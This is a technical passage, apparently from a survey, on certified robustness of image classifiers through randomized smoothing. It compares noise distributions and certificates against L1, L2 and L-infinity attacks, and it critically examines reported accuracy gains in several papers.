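Each row of the table also combines results from more than one classifier. In the rerun, the best classifier at radius 0.5 used a noise level of 0.5 and had 84 percent clean accuracy. The best at radius 4.0 used a noise level of 3.5 and had 53 percent clean accuracy. Its noise ranged from −6.1 to 6.1, while pixel brightness ranges only from 0 to 1.

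Stability training, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an input, helped most at large radii. It raised certified accuracy at radius 4.0 from 18 to 28 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 25 to 39 percent on ImageNet. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it added only one percentage point.

### Removing the sampling error

Levine and Feizi compute the smoothed score exactly by using random thresholds instead of added noise. The method draws a threshold for each pixel uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half. (They also give a version for smaller λ.) A threshold below 1 splits the brightness range in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. With a threshold of 0.6, a pixel at 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a pixel at 0.7 becomes 0.8. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original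 value.

An attack of L1 size r can move the smoothed score by at most r/(2λ), as with uniform noise. Changing a pixel by δ affects its replacement only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δ|/(2λ). The probability that any replacement changes is at most the sum of these probabilities over all pixels, which is r/(2λ). If no replacement changes, the base classifier receives the same image and gives the same output.

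This proof adds up probabilities without assuming that the thresholds are independent, so a single random number can set all of them. Each pixel's threshold is the random number plus a fixed offset, wrapping around at 2λ. The offsets are chosen when the network is trained, and they differ between pixels because otherwise the whole image would often turn grey at once. Since standard images have 256 brightness levels, the random number needs only about 510λ possible values. At a noise level of 3.5, averaging 3,091 runs of the network gives the exact score. On CIFAR-10, certification at this level took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 samples of uniform noise.

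With added uniform noise, the guarantee can fail if pixels share the same noise value. Suppose two pixels get the same noise, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the base classifier outputs 1 when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The noise cancels in the difference, so the smoothed score is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). These points are 0.4 apart in L1 distance, so independent noise would have limited the drop in score to at most 0.4.

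Exact scores make the failure probability zero. They also allow a certificate when the top class scores below one half, because the runner-up's score is also exact and doesn't have to be taken as 1 − p. The radius is then λ times the difference between the two scores. On CIFAR-10, the method's highest certified accuracy was 63 percent at radius 1.0 and 36 percent at radius 4.0, compared with 60 and 27 percent for added uniform noise.

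Levine and Feizi separated two causes of this improvement by also testing random, independent thresholds. At medium noise levels, these thresholds did about as well as added noise, so the deterministic method's gain came mainly from removing the sampling error. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from using thresholds. At a level of 3.5, about 92 percent of the pixel values carry no information under either method. Thresholding sets all of these values to 0.5, but added noise can leave them anywhere between −5.1 and 6.1, and the network has to learn to ignore them. Clean accuracy at this level, without stability training, was 65 percent with the deterministic method and 53 percent with added noise. The deterministic method computes the average exactly, but the network still classifies images that are mostly grey, so the averaged score can be far from the original model's score on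 the clean image.

### Higher figures since 2021

Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, obtained larger L1 certificates from the same classifiers and noise by using the fact that an attacked image must still have brightness values between 0 and 1. At a noise level of 3.5, changing one pixel by 4 would uncover 33 percent of the cube, but no pixel can change by more than 1. The worst possible attack of size 4 therefore changes four pixels by 1 each and uncovers 29 percent, so the score needed for a radius of 4 drops from 0.83 to 0.79.

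*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher numbers. It uses a second network to set the amount of noise for each pixel based on the image. On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 82 percent at radius 1.0 with uniform noise, and 46 percent at radius 4.0 with Laplace noise. The uniform figure drops to zero at radius 2.0, which fits the ceiling of 1.73σ, since the noise had a base variance of 1.

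But the certificate assumes that the noise settings computed from the clean image stay fixed when an attacker changes the image. A deployed system receives only the attacked image and would compute its settings from that, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones.

Lin and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies for L1, using their linear approximation on networks trained without noise. With uniform noise, they report 85.0 percent at radius 1.0 and 81.0 percent at radius 3.0 on CIFAR-10, and 66.3 and 49.9 percent at the same radii on ImageNet. Their own baselines give strong reason to doubt these figures. When they sampled uniform noise in the ordinary way, also on networks trained without noise, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 was 10.4 percent, about what a classifier gets by always predicting the same class.

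If the real average over noisy copies is that poor, a method that reports 85 percent is probably not estimating the same average. A uniform certificate at radius 3.0 needs noise of at least ±3, which is three times the full brightness range. But the approximation assumes small noise, and its theory covers only Gaussian noise.

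## Noise concentrated near the original input

For L2 attacks, the Wulff crystal is a ball, so the best noise has spherical level sets, as Gaussian noise does. But that theorem takes the volume inside each level set as given, so it does not determine how often the noise should be short or long. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that Gaussian noise is too often long. In thousands of dimensions, almost every noisy copy lands far from the input, where the original model is less likely to give the same answer as it does at the input itself. The paper's argument starts from a formula that includes both closeness to the original model and robustness.

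### The trade-off as a formula

Let p be the smoothed score at x. As before, let q₀ be the density of the noisy copies of x, and q₁ the density of the noisy copies of x + v. The total variation certificate compares q₁ with q₀. Zhang and colleagues compare q₁ with λq₀, where λ is any number from 0 upwards. For every base classifier f,

g(x + v) = λp − ∫ f(t) [λq₀(t) − q₁(t)] dt

because the average of f under q₀ is p, so the two terms in λ cancel. The integral is largest when f is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. Call this largest value the discrepancy D(λ, v). Then g(x + v) is at least λp − D(λ, v), whichever classifier f is. The attacker picks the v with the largest discrepancy. The inequality holds for every λ, so the person computing the certificate can pick the λ that gives the most:

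guaranteed score = max over λ of [ λp − max over v of D(λ, v) ]

The prediction is safe when the guaranteed score exceeds one half. Zhang and colleagues call λp the accuracy term and −D the robustness term. They prove that, for the kinds of noise they use, no better guarantee follows from p alone.

If the base classifier gives x a score of 1, then p is 1 minus the score deviation, and the condition for a certificate becomes

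λ × deviation + ∫ max(0, q₁ − λq₀) dt < 1/2

With λ = 1, this is the earlier rule that deviation and shift must sum to less than one half. A larger λ makes the deviation count for more and the shift for less. (The integral is also the allowance δ of differential privacy, with λ in the role of e^ε.) For Gaussian noise, a smoothed score of 0.9 and an attack of length σ, the terms are:

| λ | λ × deviation | Remaining shift | Guaranteed score |
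|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 2.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The best choice here is λ = 2.19, and it gives exactly the score that the Neyman–Pearson argument gives. To see why, recall that for Gaussian noise the ratio q₁/q₀ depends only on the distance travelled along v. The bracket λq₀ − q₁ is therefore positive on the near side of a plane. If the plane lies at distance aσ from x, and the attack has length r, the guarantee is

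λ [p − Φ(a)] + Φ(a − r/σ)

Changing λ moves the plane, but λq₀ and q₁ are equal on the plane, so a small move has no first-order effect on the discrepancy. The slope of the guarantee in λ is therefore p − Φ(a), which is zero when a = Φ⁻¹(p). The first term then vanishes, leaving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which gives the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

### Gaussian noise lies on a shell

A Gaussian density is highest at its centre, but in high dimensions almost no samples land near it. The volume at distance s from the centre grows like s^(d−1), while the density falls like exp(−s²/(2σ²)). Their product peaks at s = σ√(d−1), and the length of the noise varies around that value with a standard deviation of only about 0.71σ, however large d is.

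A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise has an average length of about 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The probability that a noisy copy lands within half that distance of the original image is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Changing σ moves the whole shell at once, which Zhang and colleagues consider an inefficient way to trade accuracy for robustness. For example, suppose d is 3,072 and the base classifier outputs 1 within distance 10 of x and 0 beyond it. No attack shorter than 10 can change its prediction at x.

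| σ | Typical noise length | Smoothed score at x | Exact certified radius | Radius with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1 − 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ or closer | 8.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 1 − 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ or closer | 5.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.17 | 9.4 | 0.999999 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.175 | 9.7 | 0.992 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.18 | 10.0 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.00003 | none | none |

As σ rises from 0.17 to 0.19, the shell crosses the surface of the ball and the smoothed score drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At σ = 0.19, the smoothed model gives x the other label, with an exact certified radius of 0.76 for that label.

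When σ is below 0.17, the score deviation is negligible and the exact radius approaches 10 as the noise shrinks. But a sampled certificate cannot exceed 3.8σ, so the largest in this range is about 0.65. At σ = 0.17, averaging alone reduces the prediction's safe distance from 10 to about 3.3. The certificate proves a distance of only 0.65 because it must also hold for a half-space with the same score and account for sampling error.

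The ball is an extreme case because its label depends only on the length of the noise. For a half-space, the label depends on how far the noise reaches in one direction, and its overall length hardly matters. In any single direction, Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with its peak at zero.

### Tilting the noise towards the centre

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the Gaussian density by a negative power of the length:

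density proportional to ‖z‖^(−k) × exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²))

This norm-tilted noise still has spherical level sets. The extra factor cancels part of the growth in volume with distance from the input, so the noise's length is distributed as if the noise were Gaussian in d − k dimensions. For d = 100, k = 50 and σ = 1, the typical length falls from about 10 to 7.1, while the standard deviation of the length stays at about 0.71. Reducing σ to 0.71 without a tilt would shorten the noise by the same amount but also cut that standard deviation to 0.5. The paper treats keeping this spread as keeping robustness, on the grounds that a more spread-out distribution overlaps more with a shifted copy of itself.

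The certified radius for this noise has no closed formula, but it is easy to compute from the formula above. The density falls with distance from the centre, so a longer displacement never has a smaller discrepancy, and by symmetry all directions are equivalent. Checking one displacement of length r is therefore enough. Its discrepancy is the average of max(0, λ − q₁/q₀) over draws from the noise, which can be estimated without running the network. A small batch of draws is used to choose λ, and a fresh batch is used to compute the bound, with an allowance for sampling error.

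A short calculation casts doubt on whether the spread is useful. For any noise whose density depends only on length and decreases with it, the worst base classifier when the smoothed score is near one half is a half-space through x. A small attack then lowers the score at a rate proportional to the average downward slope of the log density, which integration by parts shows is (d − 1) times the average of 1/length. So, in a given dimension, shorter noise gives a smaller certified radius, whether it is shorter because of a tilt or a smaller σ.

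In the example with d = 100, tilted noise with k = 50 gives a radius 30 percent smaller than the original Gaussian noise does at the same score. This radius is also 0.8 percent smaller than that of the plain Gaussian with σ = 0.71, which has the same root-mean-square length. The tilted noise does slightly worse because its length varies more, and the occasional very short draws raise the average of 1/length.

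The tilt does not help with the ball either. When k = 500 and the noise has the same typical length as the Gaussian at σ = 0.17, the surface of the ball is 4.4 standard deviations beyond that length instead of 4.8. The smoothed score is slightly lower, and the sampled radius is still at most about 0.65.

### The reported gains

Zhang and colleagues tested the tilt on existing networks, which Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise. They used 100,000 samples and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. For each radius, they took the best result over the available networks. The CIFAR-10 results against L2 attacks, in percent, were:

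| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 60 | 43 | 34 | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| Tilted, k = 500 | 61 | 46 | 37 | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| Tilted, k = 2,000 | 56 | 41 | 35 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

The gain was 1 to 3 points at every radius with k = 500, and 1 or 2 points on ImageNet with k = 50,000. Concentrating Laplace noise near the input in a similar way raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 34 percent against L1 attacks of size 1.0, far below the 59 percent that Yang and colleagues reached with uniform noise. The paper also has a variant for L-infinity attacks.

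These experiments did not test shorter noise. For each network, the researchers increased σ to offset the tilt, so that the noise had the same average length as the Gaussian noise used in training. With k = 500 on CIFAR-10, the only remaining difference is that the length varies by about 1.4 percent instead of 1.3 percent. For any base classifier, the smoothed scores under these two noises differ by at most about 0.04, and a network could approach that limit only by reacting to changes of about one percent in the noise length. For equal scores near one half, the certified radii differ by less than 0.01 percent.

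A gain of 3 points is therefore hard to explain, though it may come from a difference in how the two certificates were computed. The gain appears at every radius, but these results share the same images and networks, so they are not independent confirmations. They are weak evidence that noise should lie closer to the input, because the noise in these tests was no closer on average.

### Tests that found no advantage

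Yang and colleagues tested several spherical noise distributions against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10: uniform noise in a ball, noise whose density falls as a power of its length, and an exponential family that includes the norm-tilted Gaussian. As in their L1 tests, they trained new networks for each kind of noise over the same range of variances. The alternatives performed about as well as Gaussian noise, but none did better.

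In high dimensions, uniform noise in a ball rarely falls near the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, half the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.023 percent of its radius. The noise is therefore concentrated in a thin shell, as Gaussian noise is, which helps to explain why the two perform similarly.

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, worked out why such changes matter so little. They replaced the square in the Gaussian exponent with another power η, so that the density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖^η/c), and chose the constant c to keep the mean squared length at dσ². For a large number of dimensions, they derived an approximate relation between the smoothed score p and the radius R in which η does not appear:

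p ≈ Ψ( 1/2 + R/(2σ√d) )

Here Ψ is the CDF of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. The right-hand side is the probability that a random point on a sphere of radius σ√d has a coordinate below R in a chosen direction. As d grows, the distribution of that coordinate approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the relation approaches the Gaussian one, R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

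At the most common noise length L, the growth in volume balances the fall in density. The log density must therefore fall at a rate of (d − 1)/L there, whatever its formula. Nearly all draws have a length close to L, so q₁/q₀ is nearly the same for every such distribution with the same L. The derivation assumes that d is much larger than η and that the length is tightly concentrated. These assumptions hold for ordinary image noise but not for a tilt that cancels almost all the growth in volume.

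Their experiments match the formula. At an L2 radius of 1.0, powers of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gave certified accuracies between 21.5 and 21.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and between 37.9 and 38.0 percent on ImageNet. These figures come from a certificate that also measures the model under a second noise distribution. Shu and colleagues say the effect on the ordinary certificate is similar.

They also tested a much stronger tilt than Zhang and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 it used a power of 3,060 in 3,072 dimensions, so the length varied as it would for Gaussian noise in 12 dimensions. On ImageNet, the corresponding number was 8. The networks had been trained on this tilted noise, which should have favoured it, and the mean squared length was the same for both kinds of noise. The entries are certified accuracies in percent:

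| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain Gaussian | 42.6 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, strongly tilted | 42.4 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, plain Gaussian | 51.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, strongly tilted | 48.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 6.1 |

The direction of these results agrees with the calculation based on 1/length, which predicts a radius about 6 percent smaller on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent smaller on ImageNet for these tilts when scores are near one half. Within the tilted family, a higher power η makes the length less variable, and it also brought the results closer to those of the plain Gaussian. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 20.1 percent with η = 0.25 to 36.8 percent with η = 8, compared with 38.0 percent for the Gaussian.

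### How far the tests can be compared

Zhang and colleagues kept the networks fixed, so their result concerns only the averaging and the certificate. This design is relevant to anyone who wants to smooth an existing model without retraining it. Its weakness is that a network trained on one kind of noise may handle another badly, although this can hardly have mattered here because the lengths were so closely matched.

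Yang and colleagues asked which noise gives the best certified classifier when the network can be trained for it. Their result makes a large gain unlikely, but it does not exclude a gain of one point, because differences between training runs could hide a small advantage of the noise itself. Shu and colleagues combined a fixed network with training that favoured the tilt, and the tilted noise still did worse. This is strong evidence against extreme tilting but little evidence about k = 500. All three papers report accuracy against the true labels, so none of them shows whether tilted noise brings the smoothed score closer to the original model's.

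On balance, there is little reason to replace Gaussian noise with another spherical distribution when the certificate uses only the smoothed score. A general limit from Yang and colleagues supports this. It assumes that the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable, meaning that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has clearly different smoothed scores. Then the L2 radius that a modest margin can guarantee has an upper limit that does not grow with the number of pixels. Gaussian noise reaches this limit to within a constant factor.

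### Searching over all distributions

Instead of proposing a family of distributions, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2022), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Smoothing*, tried to compute the best one. They let the noise differ from input to input and have a non-zero mean, and they aimed for the largest average certified radius. That problem is intractable, so they replaced the radius with a lower bound. If the smoothed score changes by at most C per unit of distance, a true class with smoothed score g is safe up to a radius of

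(g − 1/2) / C

The smoothed score is an average, so it is linear in the noise distribution. With C fixed, finding the distribution that maximizes the bound is a linear programme with infinitely many unknowns, which the method approximates on a grid. The method also needs a limit on how fast the base classifier's score can change.

The optimized noise was tested on a network with two inputs and random weights. The network misclassified two points, and Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 left both predictions wrong. The optimized noise corrected both by shifting the average towards nearby regions where the network gives the correct label. The method is designed to maximize agreement with a known label, which at these points means changing the original model's scores by a large amount, so it is not a way to preserve that model's output.

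In a further comparison on this network, the Gaussian certificate was better on average at small σ, and the new bound was better at large σ. With the value of C used there, the new bound stays below 0.63σ even for a perfect score, whereas the exact Gaussian radius has no such limit. The new bound's advantage at large σ therefore depends on inputs where Gaussian averaging has lowered the score towards one half. The grid had 100 points along each of the two inputs. At that resolution, a CIFAR-10 image would need 100^3,072 grid points, so a practical version would have to go back to restricted families of distributions.

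*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) automatically approximates the certificate for noise from any continuous distribution and any L1, L2 or similar attack. It can also test whether a given noise distribution is optimal. This makes new distributions easier to check, because each one no longer needs a separate derivation.

Another option is to reduce the noise only on the pixels where it disturbs the model most. The 2025 work on asymmetric noise by Hong and colleagues shows that, for Gaussian noise, this reduces the certified L2 radius, which scales with the smallest noise level on any pixel. If one pixel has a noise level of 0.1 and all the others have 0.5, the certified radius is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(p), because an attacker can put the whole change into the pixel with the least noise. The full certified region is an ellipsoid that extends much further in the other directions, but the L2 radius measures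 only its shortest semi-axis.

Rostermundt and Anderson, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, try to fill the inside of the shell by combining Gaussians of different noise levels. They report large gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at intermediate radii, calculating the certified radius as σΦ⁻¹(p) with σ set to the largest noise level. However, their proof defines the noise as the sum of one draw from each Gaussian. That sum is a single Gaussian with a higher noise level than any of its parts, so it doesn't fill the inside of the shell.

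The experiments do not seem to use that sum. Summing 100 Gaussians with noise levels between 0.5 and 1 would give a noise level of 7.6, on images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, but the reported clean accuracy is close to that of ordinary smoothing at a noise level of 1. This accuracy fits a true mixture, in which each noisy copy uses one Gaussian picked at random, but the formula is wrong for a true mixture.

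Suppose the classifier is a half-space, the noise is an equal mixture of levels 0.25 and 0.5, and the input is at distance 0.5 from the boundary. The smoothed score is the average of Φ(2) and Φ(1), which is 0.909, and the formula gives a radius of 0.67. This is too large, because the smoothed prediction changes at the boundary. If the experiments did use a true mixture, the reported gains are not certified.

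## Small changes to every pixel

An L-infinity attack may change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Researchers often allow a change of 8 brightness levels out of 256 (8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is hard to see. Of the three kinds of attack, this one makes it hardest to certify a smoothed classifier while keeping it close to the original model. The noise must be strong enough to mask a change whose Euclidean length grows with the number of pixels, and noise that strong can move the smoothed score far from the original.

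### From brightness levels to Euclidean length

If all d coordinates of an image change by r, the change has Euclidean length r√d. The table also gives the lowest Gaussian noise level at which 100,000 samples can certify that length.

| Change per pixel | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: lowest σ | ImageNet: length | ImageNet: lowest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
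| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, clean accuracy had already fallen to 44 percent at σ = 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian or norm-tilted noise, certifying against an L-infinity attack of size r is equivalent to certifying against an L2 attack of size r√d.

Suppose, for example, that the base classifier labels a photograph by its average brightness. With σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet photograph, the noise on separate pixels mostly cancels, and the average moves by about 0.0013. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 8/255 moves the average by 0.031, or 24 times as much. Even if this classifier's smoothed score is 0.999, brightening or darkening every pixel by about 1/255 is enough to change the prediction. The certificate is computed from the score alone, so it has to hold for this classifier too.

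### A lower bound on the noise

Blum and colleagues prove that other noise distributions have the same problem. Their result covers any Lp norm with p of at least 2. (To compute an Lp norm, raise each absolute change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit for large p.)

Suppose a noise distribution guarantees a stable prediction under every attack of size r, for every base classifier whose top two smoothed scores differ by more than δ. The paper's result on gap thresholds then implies that the total variation distance between the noise distribution and any copy shifted by such an attack is at most δ. The rest of the proof shows that this noise must have a large norm.

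Along the direction of any permitted displacement of Euclidean length L, the noise lands in any given interval of length L with probability at most δ. This is because displacing the noise by L raises the probability of landing beyond a + L by exactly the probability of the interval from a to a + L, and no probability may change by more than δ. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/δ such intervals. Blum and colleagues deduce that its mean square along this direction is at least L²(1 − δ)/(200δ²).

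Next, they look for many perpendicular displacements that are all permitted and all long. Patterns of plus and minus signs have both properties. With four pixels, the patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) are perpendicular to one another. If d is a power of two, there are d such patterns, and scaling each to Lp size r gives it a Euclidean length of r d^(1/2 − 1/p). For other values of d, at least d/2 patterns of nearly this length exist. By Pythagoras, the mean squares along perpendicular directions add up, so

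mean squared length of the noise ≥ (r² d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) × (1 − δ)/δ²

For L2 attacks, d has the exponent 1, so the noise's root-mean-square length must grow at least like √d. No reshaping of the noise can therefore keep noisy copies at a fixed average distance from the input as the number of pixels grows. Gaussian noise already grows at this rate, so only the constant can improve. At δ = 0.2, the factor of 1/800 would still allow noise 12 times shorter than Gaussian noise with the same total variation distance.

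Applying the interval rule more carefully removes most of that room. With δ = 0.2, the least spread-out noise that satisfies the rule puts a fifth of its probability on each of five points spaced L apart. Its mean square is 2L², compared with 3.9L² for the Gaussian, so noise that satisfies the rule can be at most about 28 percent shorter than Gaussian noise in root mean square.

For L-infinity attacks, the exponent is 2, so the mean square noise per pixel must grow in proportion to d. The next table gives the root-mean-square noise per pixel for a change of 8/255 on ImageNet.

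| Score gap δ | Bound of Blum and colleagues | Bound from the interval rule | Gaussian noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 17 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Noise of 0.15 per pixel is mild, so the published constant alone would not exclude a practical method that certifies only confident predictions. The interval rule excludes such a method at a gap of 0.9. It also shows that Gaussian noise is within a factor of three of the best possible in every row.

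The noise can't be confined to a few unimportant pixels either. If we remove the noisiest pixel, the remaining noise must still hide every permitted attack on the remaining pixels, so the noisiest of those must also have a large variance. Blum and colleagues repeat this step to show that the variance must grow with d on at least 99 percent of the pixels. They add that independent noise on each pixel must be heavy-tailed, but this applies only to a distribution that stays fixed while d grows. They also prove that Gaussian noise works if σ grows like √d.

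Uniform noise in a cube, the best choice against L1 attacks, does very badly against small changes to every pixel because they move the cube along all its sides at once. To keep the score shift at 0.2 for a change of 8/255 on ImageNet, uniform noise needs a noise level of about 6,100, compared with 24 for Gaussian noise. The ideal shape, the Wulff crystal for L-infinity, would not help much, since Yang and colleagues show that a sphere comes close to it in high dimensions. In their CIFAR-10 tests, noise with spherical level sets certified more than noise whose level sets were cubes or L1 balls.

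### The useful-smoothing theorem

A lower bound on noise doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier is useless, since a model might cope with a lot of noise. Yang and colleagues therefore start from a minimal requirement on usefulness. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- Robustness: if two inputs are less than r apart and a base classifier has a smoothed score of at least 1/2 + s at one of them, its smoothed score at the other is at least 1/2.
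- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has smoothed scores that differ by at least ℓ.

The classifier in the accuracy condition can be any function at all, and it can be a different one for each pair of inputs. If no such classifier exists for some pair, then no statistical test can reliably tell their noisy copies apart. The theorem states that when s/ℓ is below a certain constant,

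r ≤ K (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C

K is another constant, and C depends on the norm. C stays bounded for L1 and L2 attacks but grows like √d for L-infinity, so the certified L-infinity radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. The theorem also covers schemes that use different noise for each input.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and measures the distance between distributions by total variation. Roughly, suppose that changing any one pixel by r moves the distribution by t. Changing all d pixels by r, with random signs, then typically moves it by at least about t√d, even though this change is no larger in L-infinity than the change to one pixel. Robustness limits t√d, so t can be at most of order 1/√d. A single pixel must therefore change by about r√d before the difference is visible in the noisy copies. The accuracy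 condition requires a change of 1 to be visible, so r can be at most about 1/√d.

For L-infinity, the accuracy condition is stricter than it looks, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in only one coordinate, by the full brightness range, are at distance 1, so the condition requires some classifier to tell them apart, which a useful image classifier doesn't need to do.

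Gaussian noise hides changes to single pixels much better than changes to objects. For example, at σ = 3.2, the lowest level in the earlier table for 8/255 on ImageNet, changing one colour value from 0 to 1 changes the smoothed score of the best possible classifier by only 0.12. The same change across a block of 7 by 7 pixels can change it by 0.73.

Averaging each 7 by 7 block shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to 32 by 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. It also reduces the noise from 3.2 to 0.46, the level needed to certify CIFAR-10 images against the same attack. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet is therefore no harder than recognising 1,000 classes from 32 by 32 images with noise of 0.46. That is difficult, but the extra pixels alone do not make certification impossible.

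Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised the noise level from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius stayed about the same, which they present as support for their prediction that the radius is proportional to σ/√d. The result also shows that doubling the noise did little harm when the extra pixels only repeated information already in the image. Their warning that noise will eventually dominate the useful information therefore applies less to higher-resolution copies of the same scene than to inputs whose extra coordinates carry separate information.

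### Bounds for narrower families of noise

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bounds the certified radius for a large class of noise distributions applied independently to each pixel. For a fixed noise level and p above 2, the largest Lp radius that can be certified shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) as the input dimension d grows.

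The average-brightness classifier gives an explicit limit of this kind for L-infinity. If the noise on each pixel is independent and symmetric with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√d. If the classifier's smoothed score is g, then by Chebyshev's inequality its threshold is at most σ/√(2d(1 − g)) from the image's average brightness, and changing every pixel by that amount is enough to reach it. With σ = 0.5 and a score of 0.99 on ImageNet, no independent, symmetric noise can certify more than 2.3 brightness levels, and Gaussian noise certifies 0.76.

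Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, drop the assumption of independence. Their L2 bound applies to any continuous distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

r < (5/√d) × (radius of the ball around the input that holds a share g of the noisy copies)

(The exact share is g divided by 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷.) Their poster summarises this as a radius that scales as 1/√d. This is consistent with the Gaussian formula, which does not contain d, because the radius of that ball grows like σ√d for Gaussian noise, making the bound about 5σ. The certified radius shrinks only if the length of the noise stays fixed as d grows. The bound also limits how close the noise can stay to the input. To certify an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet at a score of 0.999, the ball that holds 99.9 percent of the noisy copies must have a radius of at least 78.

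For p above 2, Wu and colleagues replace √d with d^(1 − 1/p) and assume the noise has the same density in every direction. They report that certified radii on real data come close to their bounds, and that training with noise eases some of the limits in practice.

The four results depend on different assumptions:

| Result | Noise covered | Attacks | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution, the same for every input | Lp with p ≥ 2 | Size of the noise |
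| Yang and colleagues | Any, including noise that depends on the input, if inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable | Any norm | Certified radius |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent noise from one distribution on each pixel | Lp with p > 2 | Certified radius at a given noise level |
| Wu and colleagues | Continuous and symmetric about the origin for L2; spherically symmetric for p > 2 | Lp with p ≥ 2 | Certified radius for noise of a given length |

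### What smoothing has certified

Smoothing did well on small images and for small changes. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.8 percent. Salman and colleagues, also using Gaussian smoothing, had certified 60.8 percent, and the best of the other methods in the comparison certified 54.0 percent. Because the noise level was only 0.12, a certificate at this radius requires the base classifier to give the same label to at least 99.98 percent of noisy copies. The smoothed classifier therefore almost always agreed with its base classifier on the certified images, but that base classifier had been trained to handle the noise.

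For larger changes, Zhang and colleagues designed a mixed-norm distribution:

density proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−k) × exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²))

Here ‖z‖∞ is the largest change to any coordinate and ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length. Among noise vectors of equal length, this density favours those that spread the change evenly over the pixels, which are also the directions of the longest L-infinity attacks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst attack changes every pixel by the full amount r, so the certificate needs to check only that one. With k = 250 and existing networks, they report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

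| Change per pixel | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58 | 42 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| Mixed-norm | 60 | 47 | 38 | 32 | 23 | 17 |

A gain of 7 points at 8/255 is large, and it is hard to explain given the average-brightness classifier. Zhang and colleagues matched the average length of the two kinds of noise, so the noise in the average brightness has almost the same standard deviation under both. With 3,072 coordinates, it is also close to normal under both. At the same smoothed score, an attack of the same size therefore defeats this classifier under either noise, so the mixed-norm certificate can't be noticeably larger than the Gaussian one.

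Any real gain has to come from higher smoothed scores. One difference in the noise could affect a network. The largest change to any coordinate is typically about 2.6 times the Gaussian noise level instead of 3.7 times. Removing these rare large changes seems unlikely to account for 7 points, and the paper does not report the scores separately.

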